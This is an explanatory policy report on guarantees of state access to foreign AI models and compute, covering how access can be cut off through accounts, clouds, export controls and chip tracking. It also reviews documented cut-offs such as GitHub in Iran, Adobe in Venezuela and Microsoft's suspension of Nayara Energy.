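# Guaranteed access to AI and the fear of being cut off

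## What is a guarantee of AI access, and who would rely on one?

Guaranteed access to AI is a commitment that a state may keep using AI systems or computing power on agreed terms, even if its relations with the supplier get worse. The idea comes up mostly in proposals for international agreements on advanced AI. Very few companies build the most capable systems, and some researchers want the number of builders to stay small, because each new one is another place where people could steal a dangerous system, misuse it or lose control of it. These researchers propose that a state accept limits on its own development of advanced AI, or never start, in return for the use of AI from elsewhere.

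*Compute* means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Researchers usually measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, written FLOP. Training produces the *model weights*, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model. Most customers don't have the weights. They have *API access*, which means they send requests over the internet to a model on the company's machines (or its cloud partner's) and get answers back. The company offering this access is the *provider*, and the government with legal power over it is the *provider state*. A *recipient state* relies on AI from abroad. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models existing at a given time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for the largest models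 yet by training compute that may also pose risks to national security.

The restraint in such an exchange could be quite strict. Most treaty proposals set a threshold of training compute above which training runs need oversight, and some ban the largest runs. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed these proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Belfield puts the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above all of these thresholds. A state that signed would need permission to train a competitive model, and the threshold would probably fall over time because better algorithms get the same result from less compute.

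Many states would give up little by forgoing frontier AI development. Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars soon and tens of billions after that. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, recommends against frontier development by middle powers such as the UK, Japan and South Korea, because catching up with the United States seems very hard. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, thinks that even the European Union will not lead at the frontier if it pools its resources. Many recipients would therefore import their AI with or without a treaty, so a guarantee would do little to restrain them. It would substantially restrain only a state with a serious alternative to importing. That state would also have the most to lose if the guarantee failed, because it would have let its own laboratories and engineers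 go.

Forethought gives an economic argument that access could be enough. AI needs factories, workers, expert knowledge and trusted brands before it creates much value, and most of these are outside the United States. If competition also stops AI companies from capturing most of the gains, a country could stay prosperous by using other people's models. Both steps are hopes, as Forethought acknowledges. If they hold, the country's prosperity would depend on continued access.

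### What a provider can promise, and what remains afterwards

"Access" can mean at least five things, and a recipient's position after losing them varies a great deal.

API use is the easiest form of access to grant and to take back. The provider can end it by closing an account or blocking a country. The recipient then loses the model but keeps the answers it already received, any data it has copies of, the software it built around the model and staff who know how to use such systems. If another provider will serve it, the disruption may last only a few weeks or months, but Chatham House warns that proprietary interfaces, data formats and training habits accumulate over time and make switching harder.

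A recipient that has the weights on its own machines can keep running the model after the provider revokes the licence, though doing so may be unlawful. It would lose access to the next model. A provider could also encrypt the weights so that they run only on hardware it controls, which would put the recipient close to the position of an API customer. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, and Chatham House considers these open-weight models a useful hedge because a government can adapt several of them without depending on one supplier. Nobody can recall a copy that a state has already downloaded, but the state needs compute to run it.

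Chips are physical goods, so the recipient keeps the ones it has after an embargo. It can still run any weights it holds and train models within the limits of its stock, but it cannot add more chips and will struggle to repair those it has. Who owns and operates the chips matters more here than where they are. If a foreign company runs the data centre, the recipient may have no right to use the machines on its own soil and perhaps no idea how to operate them.

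The loss of updates and maintenance is easy to underrate because the model at first works as it did before. Meanwhile, security flaws stay open, spare parts run short, and the model's knowledge of the world stops at its last training date. The recipient has some time, possibly years, to find another supplier, and how bad the loss is depends on whether it can.

The remaining kind, early access for security testing, has little to do with daily use. A government body examines a model before its release to learn what an attacker could do with it, so that the country can prepare its defences. Scholefield and colleagues give the example of the British and American AI safety institutes, which jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If access is withdrawn, the testers keep their methods and their findings on older models, but they get the next model only when everyone else does.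 Some tests are black-box, meaning that the examiner uses the model as a customer would. Deeper tests can involve the weights and the model's internal activity, and safety institutes may be able to run these only on models from their own jurisdiction. A recipient state might then have to rely on a foreign institute's account of the results.

These goods also depend on one another. Weights are useless without chips to run them on, and someone who has chips but lacks good weights can run only second-rate models. A promise of one may therefore be worth much less than it seems if the provider can still withhold the others.

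### Four properties of a guarantee

Two states could both be promised API access to an American model and still be in very different positions, depending on how long the promise lasts, how current the model has to be, under what conditions the provider may withdraw access, and who decides whether those conditions are met.

It makes sense to compare a guarantee's duration with the time the recipient would need to replace what it gave up. A five-year promise does little for a state that would need ten years to rebuild a research base.

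It matters how recent the guaranteed models are, because models age quickly. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. A government that secured permanent access to GPT-2 in 2019 would, by 2023, have had a guarantee of a model that hardly anyone wanted. A provider state would find it hard to promise the best model at any time, because the newest models are the ones it is most likely to consider dangerous. It could also promise something in between, such as models no more than a year behind the frontier.

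Some conditions for withdrawal are reasonable, since a provider state will want to stop serving a recipient that uses the model for attacks or secretly breaks its side of the bargain. Conditions become a problem when they are too broad. A recipient can avoid a "breach of the agreed compute limit", but a condition such as "the national security of the provider state" could cover almost anything.

Who decides whether a condition has been breached can matter more than how the condition is worded. If the provider state alone decides, even a narrow condition offers limited protection, because the recipient has nowhere to contest the finding. A joint committee, an arbitrator or an international agency could decide instead, provided that the provider state would accept the decision.

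### Proposals and offers so far

In the treaty literature, access is mainly an inducement to sign. Scholefield and colleagues describe sharing AI resources and technology as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront, and report a suggestion that it may also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. In Belfield's more specific version, an International AI Agency would promote access and benefit-sharing while also monitoring safeguards, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would then allow only states with certified regulation of frontier AI to import advanced chips. The agreement would permit a compliant state to buy chips, but obliging anyone to sell them would require a further promise.

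Chatham House advises would-be recipients of guarantees on bilateral deals. It advises a country with a strong position in one part of the supply chain to trade that position for "guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or compute infrastructure". Its example is the Netherlands, home of the only maker of extreme ultraviolet chip-printing machines. It also advises countries that choose to side with one superpower to put the access guarantees and the conditions for suspending them in writing where possible. In these deals, the recipient offers assets or loyalty in return for access and does not necessarily have to promise restraint.

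The United States has set up a programme to sell complete AI systems abroad. President Trump ordered it in Executive Order 14320 of 23 July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it on 21 October, as the law firm Steptoe recounted in *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. The International Trade Administration (2025), the Commerce agency in charge, then asked for public comment on how to select the exporters. It published the rules the following April in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (International Trade Administration, 2026). Each group of companies must offer five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications. An American company must lead the group, and American owners must normally hold at least 51 percent of the entity that owns the model, though the rules allow some exceptions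 for open-weight models and for a buyer country's own firms.

Designation brings introductions to foreign governments, priority in export licensing and referrals for federal finance, each only if US officials judge it to be in the national interest. It does not guarantee a licence, finance or a contract. Those disclaimers are meant for sellers, but they are relevant to foreign buyers too, since the listed benefits include no commitment that supply will continue.

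Companies had filed 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups, which have 19 lead companies between them, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, described a "menu" that US commercial diplomats will take to foreign customers, and a second route, opening on 30 November, for single deals that need not include every layer. By then the programme had been renamed the American SI Exports Program, with SI short for "Super Intelligence", and its intake office appears under the new name in the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). It is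 uncertain whether official backing changes much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. They were concerned with American statecraft, but a buyer might also ask what official backing adds to such a deal.

The department also tightened its controls on chip exports on the day it named the 33 groups, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless they are going to US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. A licence requirement is less strict than a refusal, and the department said it was acting because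 of the risk that chips would be diverted to other users. But the rule takes effect on publication, 60 days before comments are due.

Qatar got a firmer commitment a week later. The department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company. The other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate, so Qatar would not control two thirds of the chips. The export period ends a few weeks before the next US president takes office.

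| Proposal or offer | How long | How current | Conditions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's chips agreement | While the recipient stays certified | State-of-the-art chips | Compliance with international safeguards | An international agency certifies; exporting states control sales |
| Bilateral deal on Chatham House's advice | "Long-term" | "Advanced models" or compute | For the parties to write down | For the parties to settle |
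| American SI Exports Program | For each contract to settle | Depends on the package | US export-control law | US government, for licences |
| Qatar chip deal | Through 2028 | "Advanced chips", no generation named | Physical and remote security, customer checks | US Commerce Department monitors compliance |

Only the first row gives an international body a formal part in the decision, and nobody has built that agency. In the two American arrangements, the provider state can still stop supply, so a recipient needs some reason to believe that it never will. Chatham House calls alignment with a superpower a bet that the superpower will stay both willing and able to provide access. Forethought raises a harder case, in which the United States changes its mind after building AI so powerful that it no longer needs its allies' support. A government can mean its promise when it signs and still have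 good reasons to break it later, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Importers of nuclear fuel have faced the same doubt for decades, and the American restrictions on frontier models in 2026 made it a practical concern for AI as well. A recipient that doubts the promise has a strong reason to keep its own frontier programme in reserve, and the agreement then fails to secure the restraint that access was offered in exchange for.

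## How can a country be cut off from AI?

A country that imports its AI relies on several suppliers, any of which could stop serving it. The AI provider can close accounts, a cloud company can suspend the machines that hold the country's software and data, and a software vendor can let a licence expire. A government can block chip exports. Chips might one day also contain a remote off switch, but this is only a proposal for now.

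| Means | Who can order it | How fast it works | How narrowly it can aim | Remaining workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts, blocking a country | Provider or its government | Hours | One account or a whole country, but poorly by nationality | Another provider, a reseller, a disguised connection, open-weight models |
| Suspending cloud service | Cloud company or its government | Hours | One customer or a whole country | Another cloud, if the customer has its own copies |
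| Ending licences, withholding updates | Vendor or its government | At once if the software checks its licence, otherwise months or years | One customer or a whole country | Running the old version, lawfully or not |
| Refusing chip exports | Government with legal power over the chips | New deliveries stop at once, shortages build over years | One buyer, one use or a whole country | Existing stock, rented chips, smuggling, other makers |
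| Locating chips (in use now) | Chipmaker, as a condition for some customers | Does not stop the chip | Single chips | Sites without the tracking software |
| Disabling chips (proposed) | Whoever issues the chip's licence | At the next licence check | Single chips or a whole country | Older chips, other makers |

### Accounts, clouds and licences

The easiest method is for the provider to close accounts. It can identify customers by their logins, payment details and internet addresses, so it can block a single company or every connection from a country. Users can get around this by disguising their address or buying through a reseller abroad. These workarounds probably help a small research group more than a ministry or a hospital, which has to buy openly and needs a contract it can rely on.

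Blocking users by nationality is much harder than blocking them by location, because an internet address does not show a user's nationality. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to supply two of them to foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports the company's explanation that it had no technical means of blocking only foreigners at short notice. Over-compliance, in which a company withdraws more service than the law requires in order to avoid legal risk, has the same effect on customers, because many whom the order did not target also lose access.

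A closed account can also break other companies' products. After the June order, another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, advised businesses to search their sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents for calls to the two models (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A government may discover in this way that some of its software depends on a provider it never signed a contract with.

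A provider state does not always need a legal order to get a company to restrict access. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) recounts that the satellite company Planet Labs withheld images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone because the White House asked it to.

Suspending a cloud service does more damage, since one company may host the customer's data, applications and AI models. Even an open-weight model stops working if it runs on a rented server that is suspended. Gupta estimates that 90 percent of India's AI computing runs on American servers. A single customer with good backups can move to another cloud company, but other companies may not have enough spare chips for a whole country to move at once.

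When a software licence ends, the program stops working if it has to contact the vendor's server before it starts. Otherwise the customer can keep using it, perhaps unlawfully. Withholding updates harms the customer gradually, and the customer can write its own only if it has the code (or, for a model, the weights in a form it can retrain). France, for example, kept the source code for India's French-built Rafale fighter jets, according to Gupta, so India needs French permission for any substantial change, including fitting its own weapons.

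### Chips, including those already abroad

Refusing to sell a country chips cuts it off only slowly, because it keeps the ones it has. It may also be able to rent computing power abroad. When American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, data centres in neighbouring countries bought them and rented out the computing power, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. BIS is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.

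A rule that BIS brought into force on 19 November 2026 targets this workaround. An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the centre supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. TechCrunch estimated that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA.

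The control also applies after the chips are sold, so Washington claims a say over whom foreign-owned data centres abroad may serve. Suppose a Malaysian data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its permission, although the chips have not moved. Whoever has the hardware must get that permission, even an operator that had no part in importing it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

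BIS also maintains that its rules have prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies since 2023, which surprised much of the industry. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments contestable. If those claims are upheld, a data centre operator can't be sure that an arrangement it thought lawful when it signed will still be considered lawful three years later.

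A whole country can be penalised for what its companies do. Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the five that already need licences for advanced chips, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

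Chips can still be smuggled, at extra cost. Typically a shell company imports them legally into a third country, relabels them, ships them on and disappears. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies the trade, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). Nvidia has called the diverted volume insignificant.

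### The American legal instruments

Most of the legal authority for these measures comes from the *Export Administration Regulations*, which BIS administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use goods and software. Whether supplying an item requires a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The regulations continue to apply abroad, including when an owner sends the item to another country or transfers it to someone else in the same country. Supplying an item that needs a licence is unlawful until BIS approves it, so a long delay has much the same effect as a refusal.

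BIS keeps a list of controlled items, including advanced chips, and gives each a classification number. The Biden administration created a number for some model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule deleted the number. BIS therefore has no existing entry for frontier models.

BIS can still act against a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of supply. Nobody else can comment beforehand, and customers may hear of the letter only when their service stops. The June order to Anthropic took this form. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that such letters follow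 a different process from licences.

The letter cited two legal provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in listed countries, such as China and Russia. Yet the letter covered every foreign person in the world, so even a hospital in an allied country could lose its model. Mayer Brown calls this reach unprecedented.

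The *deemed-export* rule extends export law to people inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, this counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing controlled source code to an Indian engineer in California can therefore require the same licence as sending it to India. The June letter also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

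Sanctions lists apply to named targets, so they suit a cut-off aimed at one bank, company or ministry. Suppliers need a licence to provide controlled items to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department added seven Southeast Asian companies on 23 November 2026, including the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed. The Treasury has separate powers under a 1977 emergency economic powers law, which covers financial transactions and dealings in property as well as exports. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But the law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

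### Is a query to a model an export?

When a foreign user queries a model through an API, only text crosses the border. The June letter nevertheless treated this access as an export, and lawyers disagree about whether it is one.

The main argument against BIS having the power to regulate remote access is its own record. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when the letter went out. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 BIS rule that potential access to technology is not a "release", because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. Congress also seems to have seen a gap, since it has been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would let BIS regulate remote access. BIS itself argued for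 the bill, which would be odd if it already had the power.

The government could reply that access does give the technology away, through *distillation*. Someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers, which transfers part of the first model's ability without revealing its weights. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can also, with much work, reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes that version. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't bring that version under the rule, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should bring in access to a model.

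Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested treating individual answers, rather than the model, as the export. An answer that helps someone build a controlled item might count as "technology", and the provider has clearly released it. This seems a better legal theory than the letter's, but it would justify much narrower restrictions. The government would have to specify which answers and controlled items it meant, whereas the letter restricted two whole models.

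Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, raises a policy question behind the legal one, about which models a government should restrict. It might restrict a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do with others, or it might restrict any model with a dangerous capability, however common that capability has become. Nearly every frontier model has some sensitive capability, so the second approach could reach almost all of them. It is also easier to administer, which Hoefer thinks will make it tempting. The argument for it is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread.

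The wording of the regulations seems to favor the argument that a query is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on that basis, among others, on 23 June 2026. This should only partly reassure a foreign government, because a provider that receives a letter will probably obey first and leave the dispute to the courts, and Congress could supply the missing authority. With its November chip rule, BIS has already moved away from its old position that providing computing power is a service outside its regulations. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of that rule, and Nvidia now supports a law that would grant it.

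A guarantee of access depends heavily on what counts as the export. If the export is the transfer of a model's weights, it happens once, and a recipient that has them needs no further permission to keep running the model at home. If each query is an export, the provider state can withdraw its permission at any time.

### Slower answers and weaker models

A provider can also keep the service running but make it worse. Gupta uses the term "soft kill switch" for slowing the responses, quietly lowering the model's accuracy, or replacing the best version with an older one. She argues that a delay of 200 milliseconds could make a precision strike fail. Gupta gives no case of a government doing this to another state's AI service. This tactic would suit a provider state that wants to apply pressure without a public breach, because the provider could deny it.

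A recipient could probably detect a large drop in quality. Model answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a few bad ones prove little, but a test with enough questions averages out this variation. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80 to 77 percent. The usual statistical standards allow a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and require an 80 percent chance of catching a real drop. Meeting them takes about 2,900 questions before the change and as many new ones after it (7.84 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03²). For a fall to 70 percent, about 290 each time would be enough. A government can easily afford either test, but it would need to have run the first round while relations were still good.

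Proving intent is much harder, because providers often update their models, adjust safety filters and run short of chips, and any of these can make answers slower or worse. An API customer cannot inspect the weights to see which model answered. It could ask a friendly user in another country to run the same test, and a consistent gap between the results would be suspicious, but the provider might blame a regional data centre. The provider could also recognise the test questions and answer those properly, or weaken the model only on subjects the test does not cover, such as military logistics. Gupta proposes contracts that oblige providers to disclose material changes in capability. Such a clause would give the customer a right to complain, but the customer would still need evidence of a change.

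A recipient that runs the weights on its own machines largely avoids this problem, because it can check that the file has not changed since delivery.

### What chips can do now, and what lawmakers propose

China has raised a similar suspicion about hardware. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contain any backdoor that would allow remote control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote a few days later that a built-in kill switch would be dangerous because hackers could use it too. The regulator published no technical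 evidence of a switch, but Nvidia cannot easily prove that none exists, because a buyer has no practical way to examine every circuit.

Modern AI chips can prove their identity with a cryptographic signature, which can be combined with a timing test to give a rough location. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which sends back a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its signal, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways in that time. A slow reply proves little about the chip's location, because the network may be busy.

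Nvidia already sells a tool called Fleet Intelligence that shows customers which chips they have and where. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that some AI cloud providers outside the United States must use it so that the Commerce Department can audit them (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*). The tool tracks more than 100,000 chips but does not switch them off.

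The main proposal in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location check. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That version does not require companies to install tracking technology or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Companies could comply through site inspections, written declarations or signals from the chips. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him otherwise, though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed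 his account.

By November 2026 the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defence bill, but the White House had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress was still considering it on 3 December. Brendan Steinhauser, an advocate at the Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the pending chip measures passing as high as 65 percent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

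Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would go further, requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). China's fear would then be justified, at least for new chips, because whoever issued the licences could disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence. A buyer could no longer rely on a stock of these chips to keep working through an embargo, and would have until the next licence check to find replacements.

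## How often have digital services been cut off, and why?

There seems to be no official count of digital cut-offs, but about a dozen from 2019 to 2025 are well documented. In most, a company stopped serving customers because of sanctions or export controls, and the customers were in countries already on bad terms with the United States or the European Union, such as Iran and Russia. A few affected a single organisation or person in a friendlier place: a Dutch bank, an Indian oil refiner and the prosecutor of an international court. These are probably the most relevant to guaranteed access, because a state that signs an access agreement will usually be on decent terms with its provider when it signs.

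### Iran, Venezuela and Russia

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a service where developers store and share software code. In July 2019 it closed private storage and paid accounts to users in Iran, Syria and Crimea because of American sanctions, but left public projects open, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft-owned GitHub restricts accounts in countries facing U.S. sanctions* (2019). Tech Monitor reported that developers suddenly lost access to projects they had worked on for months. GitHub says the law prevents it from even letting restricted users download their private files. Individuals with free accounts can regain access to their code by making it public, but they cannot undo that change.

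GitHub's chief executive said at the time that the company had tried to do no more than the law required. GitHub lobbied the US Treasury for permission to serve Iran. It got a licence about 17 months after the cut-off and announced it in *Advancing developer freedom* (2021). Syrian developers waited more than four years longer, until the US relaxed its sanctions on Syria. Users in Crimea still have only limited service.

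In October 2019, Adobe gave its customers in Venezuela about three weeks' notice that it would deactivate all their accounts. It said that an executive order from that August in practice prohibited almost all transactions between American companies and people in Venezuela. But Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order* (2019) pointed out that the order was aimed at the Venezuelan government's property. A law-firm note on JD Supra had already explained that the order did not ban all transactions with the country. Guidance from the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2023), also allows Americans to deal with Venezuelans as long as no blocked person is involved.

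This is the clearest case of over-compliance in the record, although Adobe's caution is understandable. The order's definition of the government included everything the government owned or controlled and anyone acting on its behalf. A company that sells subscriptions online can't easily tell which customers are buying for a ministry or a state oil company.

Adobe first told customers that the US sanctions order also forbade refunds, then changed its mind after Reuters and the BBC covered the story, according to *Adobe to refund Venezuelan users affected by US sanctions* (Thacker, 2019). The company had stopped selling permanent licences, so artists without an account would have had no lawful way to use its current programs. Adobe later obtained a US licence, restored service to anyone who had lost it and gave Venezuelan subscribers 90 free days.

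Russian companies had far longer to prepare. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia. Oracle suspended its operations there and SAP paused its sales, DCD reported. Many existing customers kept their services for another two years. In December 2023, the EU banned the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to the Russian government and Russian companies. The ban also covers updates, and suppliers had until 20 March 2024 to end existing contracts, according to the European Commission's *Software* (2024).

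Microsoft wrote to Russian customers that they would lose its cloud products, and any data stored in them, after a deadline. BleepingComputer (2024) reported that more than 50 products were affected and that Microsoft put the deadline off to the end of March after talks with Softline, a Russian distributor. *Microsoft Blocks Russian Corporate Clients From Cloud Services, Vendor Says* (The Moscow Times, 2024) reports that disconnections then began in stages and that individual users kept their access. Microsoft, an American company, gave European law as its reason for cutting off these customers. The United States did not ban cloud services for the same types of software until 12 September, months later, under OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071* (2024).

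### A Dutch bank and an international prosecutor

In April 2022, the United States sanctioned Amsterdam Trade Bank, which had 23,000 private account holders and a Russian parent, Alfa Bank. The EU had sanctioned the bank's ultimate owners but not the bank itself, as the insolvency scholar Wessels notes. GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt* reports that Microsoft cut off the staff's e-mail, Amazon gave notice that it would withdraw cloud storage, and another supplier ended the bank's link to the European payment system. Although the bank was solvent, a Dutch court declared it bankrupt on 22 April.

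Losing its software was only part of Amsterdam Trade Bank's trouble. Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS had blocked its accounts, and a last attempt to sell it had failed the evening before. It might well have collapsed even if its e-mail had kept working. Sterling (2022) reported in *Amsterdam Trade Bank, part of Russia's Alfa Bank, declared bankrupt* that the Dutch deposit guarantee covered customers up to €100,000 each. But the collapse also affected 93 employees in the Netherlands.

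The trustees winding up the bank then needed its records. Amazon soon cooperated. Microsoft refused to give them unhindered access because it feared American penalties, according to Techzine's *Microsoft hinders Amsterdam Trade Bank’s bankruptcy case*. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Faces Dutch Fines in Bankruptcy of Russia-Linked Bank* reports that a Dutch court ordered Microsoft to comply or pay €10 million a day, up to €100 million. A court in the customer's country could put pressure on an American provider, presumably because Microsoft had enough business in the Netherlands for the threat to matter. But the order was about old records and came too late to help the bank.

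The facts are less clear for Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. President Trump imposed sanctions on him on 6 February 2025. That May, Quell (2025) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's e-mail address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Her sources were court staff. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that none of the company's actions had ended its services to the court, according to JusticeInfo (2026).

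Both accounts could be true, since the court could have kept its service while one official lost his account. It is still disputed who decided to disconnect him. Microsoft told the New York Times that it had suspended the account in consultation with the court (Satariano and Smialek, 2025). It later apologised to a committee of British MPs for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the episode, but maintained that it had never suspended services to the court and that the court decided which users had access (Briefly, *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*). If the court did remove its own prosecutor to protect everyone else's service, a list of suspensions by providers would miss similar cases.

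### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy is an Indian company whose refinery at Vadinar can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. It has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity and about 7 percent of the country's fuel stations, according to S&P Global. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of Nayara. The EU included Nayara in its eighteenth package of Russia sanctions on 18 July 2025, mainly because of that stake, according to WorldECR (2025).

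The listing restricted people and companies under EU jurisdiction from dealing with Nayara, directly or indirectly, as Covington's *EU Imposes Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2025) explains. It did not bind companies in India. The United States had not matched the EU's new measures, according to Reed Smith's *EU-nough Russian oil* (2025), but Microsoft has a large business in Europe and could have faced penalties there. The EU also allowed no wind-down period, so a company that thought the sanctions applied to it had no time to discuss alternatives with Nayara.

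Within ten days Microsoft had suspended its services to Nayara. Employees lost Outlook e-mail and Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, and the company turned to India's Rediff for e-mail, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara complained that it could not reach its own data or use tools it had fully paid for, The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reported. Nayara called the suspension abrupt and blamed it on Microsoft's own interpretation of the sanctions.

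Nayara went to the Delhi High Court under India's arbitration law, arguing that Microsoft had broken its contract. The court issued a notice on Monday 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, just before the hearing, and the court closed the case but left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. The court never had to rule on whether a European sanction could excuse Microsoft from an Indian contract.

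Microsoft's reasons for restoring Nayara Energy's services are unclear. The EU listing was still in force, so perhaps the suspension had gone further than the law required. Microsoft might also have received reassurance from European officials, or decided that a fight in India was the greater risk. Its statement, quoted in Bizz Buzz's *Microsoft Restores Services to Nayara Energy Amid EU Sanctions*, mentioned only ongoing discussions with the EU about continuity of service.

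Nayara had much less success with SAP, a German company whose software large businesses use for accounts, stock and purchasing. SAP stopped supporting Nayara on 24 July. According to the Delhi High Court (2025), Nayara wanted back the keys it needed to install the software on new hardware and to modify it, as well as experts to deal with faults. In September the judge refused urgent relief and said he would first consider SAP's written reply, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*.

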